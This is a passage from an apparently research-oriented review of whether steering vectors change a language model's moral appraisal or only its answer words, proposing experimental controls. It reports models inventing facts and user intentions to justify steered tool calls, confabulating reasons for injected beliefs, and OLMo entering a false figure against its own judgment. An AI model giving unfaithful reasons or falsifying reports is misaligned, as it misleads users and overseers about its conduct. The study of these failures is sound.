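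Reversing the question while keeping the projected vector is more informative. If the vector still raises the gap of "yes" over "no" by 1.5 on both "Was it wrong?" and "Was it acceptable?", later layers have rebuilt a preference for "yes". If it raises the gap by 1.5 on the first question and lowers it by 1.5 on the second, the remaining effect depends on the moral verdict, not on the word "yes".

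Jang and colleagues made part of this comparison for correctness, using a vector without the projection. When they added their readout direction at a middle layer, the gap between the letters for "correct" and "incorrect" rose by 1.30 per unit of steering when A meant correct and by 0.46 when B did. By the same arithmetic as before, 0.88 per unit is due to the meaning of the answer and 0.42 to a preference for the letter A.

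## What free-text justifications show about a steered verdict

Suppose a steered model says that the clerk acted wrongly and explains that altering the receipts deceived the owner. This explanation may be evidence that steering changed the model's appraisal, because a preference for the word "wrong" alone would not explain why the model mentioned the receipts.

But a model tends to justify whatever verdict it has given, so an unsteered model forced to say "wrong" might have mentioned the receipts too. Asking for the reasons first helps less than one might expect, because a model's answer is often fixed before it writes any reasoning.

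### Fitting reasons without steering

Unsteered models readily justify their answers with reasons other than the ones that led to them. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) examines 3,578 explanations from models that had given up an answer under pressure. The models mostly justified the change by arguing about the content of the question, whether the prompt attributed the rival answer to experts or to nobody. Some also appealed to other people's opinions that were not in the prompt.

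Models seem to change their moral reasoning to fit a new answer more easily than their factual reasoning. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) examines the written reasoning of models that gave in to social pressure. On factual questions, the reasoning still reached the correct conclusion in 34.8 per cent of cases, and only the final answer followed the pressure. On moral questions, this happened in 16.0 per cent of cases, and in another 81.6 per cent the reasoning followed the suggestion too. Most moral scenarios allow some argument for either verdict, while facts limit what a model can plausibly argue.

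The sophistication of a model's reasons is no better a guide to its moral appraisal. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) finds that 13 models used the language of mature moral reasoning almost regardless of the dilemma, and that some gave justifications that didn't match the action they chose.

The reasons a model gives depend partly on whether it writes them before or after its verdict. Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025), in *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, gave models 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. The models appealed more to duties and fairness when they wrote their reasons before deciding, and more to outcomes when they wrote them afterwards. A steering study that compared steered reasons written before the verdict with unsteered reasons written after it could therefore mistake an effect of order for an effect of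 the steering vector.

### Answers settled before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether steering can change an answer a model has settled on in advance. They gave five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters yes/no questions about anachronisms, logic, sport and social norms. Only the social norms questions are moral, such as whether "telling on people" is appropriate.

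Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". The researchers took the model's activations at that point, before it had written anything, and computed the difference between the mean for questions it later answered "yes" and the mean for those it later answered "no". The resulting direction predicted the final answer on new questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on social norms in every model, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logic, where written reasoning improved accuracy most.

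The models hardly needed their reasoning to answer the moral questions, since replacing it with an ellipsis changed at most 2 per cent of the answers. Replacing it with reasoning for the opposite answer changed 10 to 38 per cent, so the answers were not completely fixed before the reasoning.

Cox and colleagues then steered along the direction at every token after the prompt, pushing against answers the model had got right. This flipped more answers than steering with random vectors of the same length did. GPT-5-mini judged whether the reasoning behind the flipped answers had true premises and whether the conclusion followed from them. The table gives its labels for 200 randomly chosen cases from all four tasks, which it judged twice to test consistency.

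| Premises | Does the conclusion follow? | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| All true | Yes | 5 | 2 |
| All true | No | 40 | 35 |
| At least one false | Yes | 47 | 41 |
| At least one false | No | 108 | 122 |

When a steered model states true premises and then draws a conclusion that doesn't follow from them, steering has changed the answer without changing the reasons. This seems to have happened when Gemma 2 2B wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall and then rejected the statement that they were. The researchers left the vector on while the model wrote its final answer, and they acknowledge that the vector may have acted directly on the answer words.

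False premises that support the new answer are harder to explain as a preference for "yes", because the model writes them before it answers. Cox and colleagues take them as evidence that the direction carries meaning. In Gemma 2 2B, one end of the direction for social norms pointed towards "benefit" and the other towards "warning" and "nightmare", among many meaningless word fragments. Still, the vector may have changed the answer the model was heading for, and the model may then have written premises to support it.

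The judge's labels are less informative for moral questions. Without steering, Qwen 2.5 1.5B said that telling on people was not appropriate. With steering, it described this as whistleblowing, called it commendable and answered "yes". GPT-5-mini marked the description as a false premise, since telling on someone usually means reporting something trivial. But a model whose appraisal of the act had become more favourable might describe it this way too. The judge also had access to the benchmark's answer and to the fact that the model had contradicted it. That is reasonable for a logic puzzle, where no sound argument leads to a false conclusion, but on a moral question it makes almost any defence of the new verdict look faulty.

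### Reasons invented for a steered action

Models that are trained to reason at length also invent support for steered decisions. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues studied whether Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B would call a software tool or reply without one in *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026). They built a steering vector from activations just before the reasoning began. At the highest strength, it flipped 11 to 79 per cent of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of steering, while a vector from an unrelated true/false task flipped none.

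In one example, a user asked Qwen to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool controlled the volume. The unsteered model responded that it couldn't play music. The steered model identified the same problem, then reasoned that the volume tool might be what the user wanted and set the volume to 100.

Two other language models sorted Qwen's steered reasoning into six categories. On one benchmark, they agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering had made Qwen call a tool. By their classification, Qwen had invented facts, settings or user intentions in 53 of these cases and dismissed an obstacle on weak grounds in the other five. They also agreed on 27 cases in which steering had stopped Qwen from calling a tool, and found no invented support in any of them. In 18 of these, Qwen mainly hesitated and reconsidered at greater length. For example, when asked to find a unisex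 salon in Pleasanton, it questioned whether it also needed the name of the state and ended by asking for more information.

This difference may depend more on the decisions than on the vector. To justify calling an unsuitable tool, a model has to assume something the prompt doesn't support, but it can justify not calling one just by raising a doubt, which is nearly always possible. Moral verdicts are often like the second case because the scenario already contains facts that support either verdict. A model can condemn the clerk by citing the receipts or excuse the clerk by citing the small sum. An explanation with no invented facts is therefore weak evidence that the model's appraisal produced the verdict.

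The two judges knew which action each response ended in and which way the researchers steered, so they may have found the rationalisation they expected. Esakkiraja and colleagues presented each pair of responses in both orders, which controls for order effects but not for the judges' expectations.

It is not clear how easily steering changes the decisions of reasoning models in general. Cox and colleagues barely changed GPT-OSS-20B's answers, and suggest that reasoning models work out their answers while they write. The high flip rates in Qwen3-4B are evidence against this as a general rule. Esakkiraja and colleagues left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering tests because its architecture sends each token through only some of the model's parts, which requires a different steering technique. Its architecture, rather than its training, may therefore explain why steering had so little effect on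 its answers.

Both studies kept steering while the model wrote its reasons. *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (Ou, 2026) shows that an intervention can shape the reasons even after it has ended. Ou altered the internal state of six reasoning models as they read a request for a haiku, substituting a different topic for the one requested, then let them write normally. When asked to repeat the request, the models gave the substituted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. In the four models whose poems could be scored, 99 per cent of the haikus were on the substituted topic.

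When a warning in the prompt contradicted the substituted topic, or only hinted that something was wrong, one of the models invented a story about the user in 29 per cent of cases, typically that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. In the rest, it continued with the substituted topic. Ordinary steering vectors did not reproduce the effect. At low strength, the models kept to the true topic, and at strengths high enough to change the topic, their text broke down into repetition. The result shows that a model can give reasons defending an altered state long after the alteration, but not that a typical moral vector produces such a state.

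### Moral reasons under steering

Most of these tasks aren't moral, and direct evidence on moral reasons is thin. In an early experiment, Tlaie (2024, *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*) asked Gemma-2B whether someone should report a parent who has committed a crime. Tlaie steered the model with two instructions, one stating that only duties matter and the other that only consequences do. The method rescaled the model's activations to make them more like those for one instruction and less like those for the other, rather than adding a fixed vector.

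Tlaie intervened on each of the model's 18 layers separately and sampled five replies each time. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus classified each reply by school of ethics. Steering towards consequences produced more utilitarian replies, and steering towards duties produced more replies based on fixed values. In the published examples, the verdict stayed the same (the parent should be reported) and only the reasons changed.

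So a model's reasons and its verdict can each change without the other. But the experiment doesn't establish that Gemma weighed the case differently. The steering instructions contained the words "duties" and "consequences", and a reply that merely repeated them could count as Kantian or utilitarian. Xu and Sun found much weaker control when they used stricter scoring. Tlaie's result also comes from a single dilemma.

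Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, steered much larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, by adding a utilitarian vector while they reasoned about moral scenarios in four written steps. The researchers built the vector from the difference in activations between unsteered answers that kept to one ethical framework throughout and those that switched between frameworks.

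Without steering, Qwen's final verdicts matched the benchmarks' answers 2.8 percentage points more often on scenarios where its reasoning had kept to one framework than on those where it had switched. With steering, the difference grew to 4.0 points. In Llama, it fell from 1.3 points to −0.2. Only the steered models ran in a compressed 4-bit form, so compression may account for some or all of these changes.

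These runs also do not show whether steering changed the reasons. Huang and colleagues estimate that the vector could reduce switching between frameworks by 6.7 per cent in Llama and 8.9 per cent in Qwen, but they calculated this from stored activations without generating any text. A study of justifications would have to compare steered with unsteered reasoning from the same compressed model.

### Making the reasons informative

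The most useful control holds the verdict fixed. A researcher can write "wrong" or "acceptable" into the reply and have the model continue with an explanation, with and without steering. The invented figures below give the share of explanations that mention deceiving the owner.

| Model | Made to say "acceptable" | Made to say "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20% | 70% |
| Steered, if only the answer word changed | 20% | 70% |
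| Steered, if the appraisal changed | 45% | 85% |

Without a fixed verdict, the researcher would compare the unsteered model's explanations of "acceptable" with the steered model's explanations of "wrong". Mentions of deception would rise from 20 to 70 per cent even if steering had changed only the answer word. With the verdict fixed at "wrong", the same vector makes no difference. If steering changed the appraisal, it raises mentions of deception by 15 points in explanations of "wrong" and by 25 in explanations of "acceptable", where the verdict conflicts with the model's new appraisal. A vector that only makes the model write more about dishonesty would also raise both figures, so the researcher should repeat the test with a clerk who has deceived nobody.

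If the steered model gives its reasons before its verdict, a researcher can show those reasons to an unsteered copy and ask the copy for a verdict. In the clerk example, steering moved the gap from −0.9 to +1.2. If the unsteered copy reaches +0.3 after reading the steered reasons, the text alone can account for 1.2 of the 2.1 shift, and the other 0.9 depends on the vector. The reasons must not announce the verdict, or the copy will repeat it. When Cox and colleagues swapped one piece of reasoning for another, they guarded against this by cutting off any sentence that gave the answer away. Even with this precaution, the test shows only how persuasive the reasons are and can't establish whether the steered model relied on them.

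Researchers can also choose when to stop steering. If they steer during the reasoning and stop before the final answer, which Cox and colleagues leave to future work, the vector can't directly affect the answer words. If they steer only up to the verdict, it can't directly affect the wording of the explanation that follows.

Stopping the steering after the verdict doesn't return the model to its unsteered state, because later tokens still draw on what the model computed at the steered ones. A researcher can remove that influence by giving an unsteered model only the text of the scenario and the verdict. If its explanations match those from the run where steering stopped partway, the verdict's text is enough to account for them. If they differ, something in the steered activations has carried over, though it need not be a moral appraisal, as Ou's haikus show.

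The people or models who rate the reasons should not be shown the verdict or told whether steering was on, because this kind of information can determine the rating. Huang and colleagues asked three people to rate how coherent the moral reasoning was, without telling them which ethical framework each step used. They gave almost identical average scores, between 81.2 and 81.3 out of 100, to reasoning that kept to one framework and reasoning that switched. A language model rated the two differently, but it was given the framework labels and instructions that tied high scores to keeping to one framework. The human raters agreed only modestly with one another, so they may have missed a real difference, but the model's ratings largely reflected the labels and instructions.

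In the clerk's case, the researcher could remove the verdict and words such as "wrong" from each explanation, then ask raters which facts it uses and whether each fact counts for or against the clerk. Some explanations will still reveal the verdict, so the researcher should also ask the raters to guess it and check how often they are right.

### A new feature and a restated label

Suppose the unsteered model excuses the clerk because £10 is a small sum and the clerk was protecting a colleague. After steering, it might give either of these explanations:

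- "The sum was small, but the clerk changed the receipts so that the owner would never find out."
- "It was wrong because it was unacceptable, and people should not behave like that at work."

The second explanation repeats the verdict in other words. It contains no fact about the clerk and would suit any misconduct at work, so a rater who couldn't see the verdict could record only disapproval. A vector that made condemning words more likely would be enough to produce it. The explanation doesn't rule out a changed appraisal, since a small model may produce poor explanations, but it adds nothing to the evidence from the verdict.

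The first explanation cites a fact that the unsteered model had left out. This still may not be evidence of a changed appraisal, because an unsteered model made to defend "wrong" would probably mention the receipts too. But the explanation leads to a prediction that the researcher can test with a new version of the scenario, in which the clerk sees the theft and says nothing but leaves the receipts alone. The researcher measures the gap for this version with and without steering.

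If steering made the model give more weight to the false receipts, steering should now have less effect. If the shift falls from 2.1 to 0.6, then 1.5 of the original shift depended on the receipts. If the shift stays at 2.1 and the model now cites the clerk's silence instead, steering probably produced the verdict first and the model then used whatever reason was available. If the model still cites altered receipts, it is inventing support, as Qwen did when it treated a volume control as a way to play a song.

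## Whether steering a moral judgment changes later choices

A model can write reasons to fit a steered verdict, so a decision that doesn't involve a verdict may be a better test. After reading about the clerk and the missing £10, the model could decide whether the clerk or another employee should lock up the shop tomorrow. The model would answer with a name, so a vector that only promotes the word "wrong" should not affect its choice. If steering made the model's appraisal of the theft harsher, it should choose the clerk less often.

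This prediction assumes that the unsteered model uses its appraisal when it hands out the keys, and that the vector can't affect the choice directly. Researchers have to check both assumptions.

### How closely choices follow verdicts without steering

In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) measured how often models act against their own moral judgment. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana works in a hospital office and must report the average emergency-room wait. The true figure is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 earns a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. In one call, the model says which option Dana should choose and why. In a separate call, the prompt tells the model that it is Dana and asks it to choose an option by letter. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

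In 19 per cent of the scenarios used for the main comparison, OLMo usually chose the option that broke the norm, even though it had judged another option right. Without the incentive, it did so in 10 per cent of the same scenarios. Reblitz-Richardson selected these scenarios because OLMo's actions in them were mixed or contradicted its judgment, so 19 per cent is not an estimate of the rate for moral scenarios in general. Some of the gap between judgment and action also comes from the format, since the model reasoned before judging but chose an action without reasoning first.

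The test detected this gap in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but not in Tulu 3, which the research institute Ai2 trained from the same Llama weights, or in Qwen2.5-7B.

Verdicts and choices could agree perfectly without one depending on the other, because both could respond separately to the same facts. A steering study therefore needs to estimate how far choices move when verdicts move. Suppose that changing the clerk's story raises the verdict gap ("wrong" minus "acceptable") by 4.0 and the model's preference for giving the keys to the other employee by 1.0. At that ratio, a vector that shifts the verdict by 2.0 should shift the choice by about 0.5. If random vectors often shift the choice by 0.6, failing to find an effect is only weak evidence that the choice doesn't depend on the verdict. The estimate of 0.5 may also be too high, because new facts can affect the choice in ways that don't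 involve the appraisal.

The link between a steered judgment and later choices can depend on the task as well as the model. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) first had models pick a side on contested questions, including 50 moral dilemmas. They then built a vector from the difference between a model's activations when it agreed with the user's side and when it disagreed. Scores run from +4, for a reply that strongly backs the model's own side, to −4, for one that strongly backs the other. When users asked for help thinking through a hypothetical case, steering against the model's side moved Qwen3.8-27B's average score from +1.29 to −1.76. A random vector of the same strength did not reverse the replies. Ministral 14B's replies also reversed, though about half of them were garbled at that strength. Muse Glimmer 30B's replies barely moved.

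The same vector had little effect when the user asked for the best argument for a given side, and all three models still argued for that side. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that the models form a judgment in both tasks but use it only when advising. If a researcher had tested only the requested arguments, the vector would have seemed to affect only the model's stated position. However, these arguments already scored close to the maximum, so steering had little room to strengthen them. The vector also stayed on while the models wrote their advice, so it may have changed the advice without changing the judgment behind it.

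### Keeping the vector away from the choice

One remedy is to steer the model only before the verdict, keep the verdict's wording fixed, and measure a later choice. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Says Block, Still Acts*, using workplace rules instead of moral norms. Their models read about a task, some software tools and a policy that forbids one possible action. The transcript then gave the safety judgment "BLOCK" and a request for the final action. The researchers added a vector once, just before "BLOCK", and measured how much the model's preference for the forbidden action fell afterwards.

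| Model | Shift in the judgment towards "BLOCK" | Later shift away from the forbidden action | Shift from a vector built for the action and added there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 4.17 | 0.0009 | 0.044 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18.73 | −0.0001 | 0.212 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 6.03 | 0.0013 | 0.094 |

The action scores are averages over the tokens of a whole tool call, so only the last two columns are directly comparable. In all three models, the judgment vector's effect on the action was indistinguishable from that of a random vector.

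The way Chen and colleagues built the vector weakens this apparently strong evidence that steering a judgment leaves later choices alone. They looked for the direction at the last token that most changes the gap between "ALLOW" and "BLOCK", a method likely to produce an answer-token effect. The policy and the task also remained in the prompt with their activations unaltered, so the model could use them again when it chose an action.

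A second experiment avoids the first problem. The researchers replaced the activation just before the judgment with one from a matching scenario whose policy allowed the action. The later action again hardly changed when the word "BLOCK" was held fixed. When Mistral wrote its own judgment, the action shifted strongly in the cases where the swap changed the written word. Supplying "BLOCK" in the prompt also shifted the actions of all three models. The written verdict can therefore change the choice by itself, so a study that lets the model write a steered verdict before choosing may only measure how consistent the model is with its own text.

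In *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), researchers steered an image-reading model towards fear and caution. The model first wrote descriptions of hazards and then rated them. Steering only the descriptions produced 94.4 per cent of the full increase in how many of the truly "Red" cases the model caught, while steering only the ratings produced 5.6 per cent. Steering also changed the descriptions, so the effect may have passed through their wording. The researchers could test this by giving an unsteered copy of the model only the steered descriptions, as with the written reasons in the clerk example.

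### Refusing is a poor measure of judging

A harsher view of the clerk and a general tendency to refuse could produce the same result in the cover story test. In the paper on what refusal reads, Reblitz-Richardson measured how closely refusing and judging are related by comparing the judgment direction at the decision token with a direction that separates refused from accepted requests.

| Model | Cosine between refusing and judging | Level that 95 per cent of comparable random pairs stay below |
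|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The evidence for Qwen is weaker because its cosine is closer to the random level and both figures depend on how the activations are scaled. Reblitz-Richardson overstates the OLMo and Llama results by describing them as active separation. If OLMo used the roughly 15 effective dimensions at its decision token equally, two random directions would have a cosine below 0.10 about 30 per cent of the time. The result shows no detectable relation between refusing and judging, so a changed refusal is still poor evidence of a changed judgment.

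Two directions can be unrelated and still depend on the same information earlier in the network. In OLMo, a swap along 16 moral directions reproduced 66 per cent of a full swap's effect on judging but only 24 per cent of its effect on refusing. The experiment used 42 matched pairs of requests, too few to establish the difference firmly. In a similar test on Llama, the figures were 79 per cent for judging and 85 per cent for refusing. Llama's refusals therefore seem to depend on broad moral content, and a changed appraisal might well affect them.

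Steering with Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction also makes models refuse harmless requests. Asking the model to choose which employee gets the keys avoids this problem, because the model helps the user whichever employee it picks.

### Sharing money in economic games

Economic games offer choices of this kind with outcomes that are easy to measure. In the Dictator Game, one player receives some money and decides how much to give to another. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) built an altruism vector for Qwen2.5-7B from altruistic and non-altruistic answers to 50 moral dilemmas, on topics such as helping co-workers and giving to charity. Without steering, the model gave away an average of $15 out of $100. With the vector added at three times its natural length, it gave as much as $55. Subtracting the vector had weak and inconsistent effects, and strong subtraction even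 increased giving.

Sun and Zhang built a vector from discussions of moral dilemmas, and it changed how a model divided money. But they applied the vector while the model was deciding, and they built it from answers the model gave when instructed to behave altruistically. It could represent a willingness to give rather than a view about whether someone else's act was wrong. A second vector, for how altruistic the model expects other players to be, changed its predictions about others more than the first did, so a model's own conduct and its view of other people's conduct seem partly separate.

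In their forgiveness experiments, steering towards forgiveness led GPT-4.1-mini to rate the model's free-text answers as more forgiving. But the model's choices became less forgiving in games where a partner had earlier betrayed its trust. It wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent a cautious sum of around $30. If the experiments had measured only free-text answers, the steering would have looked successful.

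Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, tested whether one vector works across several games. They told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to play the Dictator Game either generously or selfishly, and built a vector from the sparse autoencoder features that differed between the two. They used this vector in the Trust Game, in which an investor sends money to a partner who may return some of it. With no instruction about character, the model invested 16.4 per cent of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2 per cent, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8 per cent.

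The vector hardly changed the answers to three reasoning puzzles, so it does not raise or lower every number. But those puzzles have correct answers, and a choice of amount without one may be easier to shift. Some of the features also promote words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal". These words name possible answers in games about dividing money, so steering may be changing only the answer words in choices as well as in verdicts.

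Some games are also ambiguous. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steer Llama-3.3-70B towards altruism and record whether it accepts offers of 10 to 100 tokens out of another player's 100. If it rejects an offer, neither player gets anything. An altruist might accept a small offer for the other player's sake, but a player who only wants tokens would accept it too.

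### Good conduct and the next decision

*Echoes of Deeds* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026) comes closer to the clerk test because its vector concerns someone's past conduct. The prompts describe something a character did, then ask the model to decide for that character in an unrelated situation. In one, Alex has received €30 by mistake and can return all, half or none of it. The researchers built the vector by subtracting activations for neutral histories from those for morally good ones, then added it to the activations for prompts with neutral histories.

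The researchers tested eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, using vectors scaled to an average of 10 per cent of the residual stream's length. Adding the vector raised the probability of the morally best option by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered the probability by up to 16.4. They rotated the option labels, so a preference for one label can't explain the average effect. In 14 of 16 comparisons, the vector had a larger effect than one built from pleasant events with no moral content, which suggests that positive mood alone doesn't explain the result.

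The vector was applied throughout the prompt, including at the token where the model chose, so it could have pushed the model towards returning the money without changing how the model judged Alex. The written histories have a similar problem. When La Cava and Tagarelli attributed the good deed to a different person, its effect shrank in four models, but it still influenced the choice in three. In those three, reading about good conduct may encourage it, whoever was responsible.

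As with verdicts, an effect can be clear in the odds but barely visible in the probabilities. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector multiplied the odds of the best option by about 12 but raised its average probability by only 0.8 points.

### From moral frameworks to voter advice

*Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports a test of transfer from moral reasoning to political answers. The test used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that compares voters' policy views with those of the parties. Vectors for positive emotions moved Mistral-7B's answers to the left, and those for negative emotions moved them to the right. The ranking of parties stayed essentially fixed in all 84 steered conditions. Two other models were of little use for this test because they gave the same answer on most policies, Qwen2.5-7B on 89 per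 cent and Gemma-2-9B on 95 per cent.

The researchers built another vector from the contrast between duty-based and consequence-based reasoning. In Mistral, it shifted answers to a test of moral reasoning in the expected direction, but the effect did not carry over to the Wahl-O-Mat or the study's other political test. In Gemma, the vector had no effect even on the moral test.

The Mistral result could mean that the vector changed only how the model answers moral questions. It could also mean that Mistral's policy views don't depend on whether it reasons from duties or consequences, since either can support a higher minimum wage. To decide between these explanations, researchers could instruct the unsteered model to use each framework. If its policy answers stayed the same, there would be no reason to expect a framework vector to change them. If they changed, the vector's failure to change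 them would count against the idea that it controls the framework. This comparison is worth making because Xu and Sun found that instructions separated two such frameworks far better than steering did.

### The missing experiment

Few studies measure both a model's moral verdict and its later choice while steering with the same vector. Chen and colleagues did so for workplace rules, and Hollbeck and colleagues compared moral reasoning with policy answers. The studies of games and past conduct measured choices but not whether steering changed the model's verdict on an act.

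In the missing experiment, researchers would add a moral vector only at the tokens that describe the clerk's theft. The model would then judge the theft in some runs and choose which employee gets the keys in others. No verdict would appear before the choice, so the model could not be following one it had already written. The researchers would swap the two employees' names and positions between trials, and would check beforehand that the unsteered model could choose either one.

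Suppose steering moves the verdict by 2.0, and the unsteered model's behaviour predicts that a change of that size will shift the choice by 0.5. Suppose also that random vectors rarely move the choice by more than 0.1. A shift near 0.5 would then be evidence that steering changed the appraisal, while a shift near zero would suggest that the vector mainly affects how the model answers questions about wrongness.

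To test whether the effect is specifically moral, the researchers could also describe both employees' handwriting and ask the model which of them should write the price labels. If steering makes the model avoid the clerk for this job as much as for the keys, it has probably lowered the model's opinion of the clerk in general. They should also steer only the description of the other employee, who has done nothing wrong. If the model then denies that employee the keys as often as it denied them to the clerk, the vector is making the model reject anyone whose description is steered, whatever that person did.
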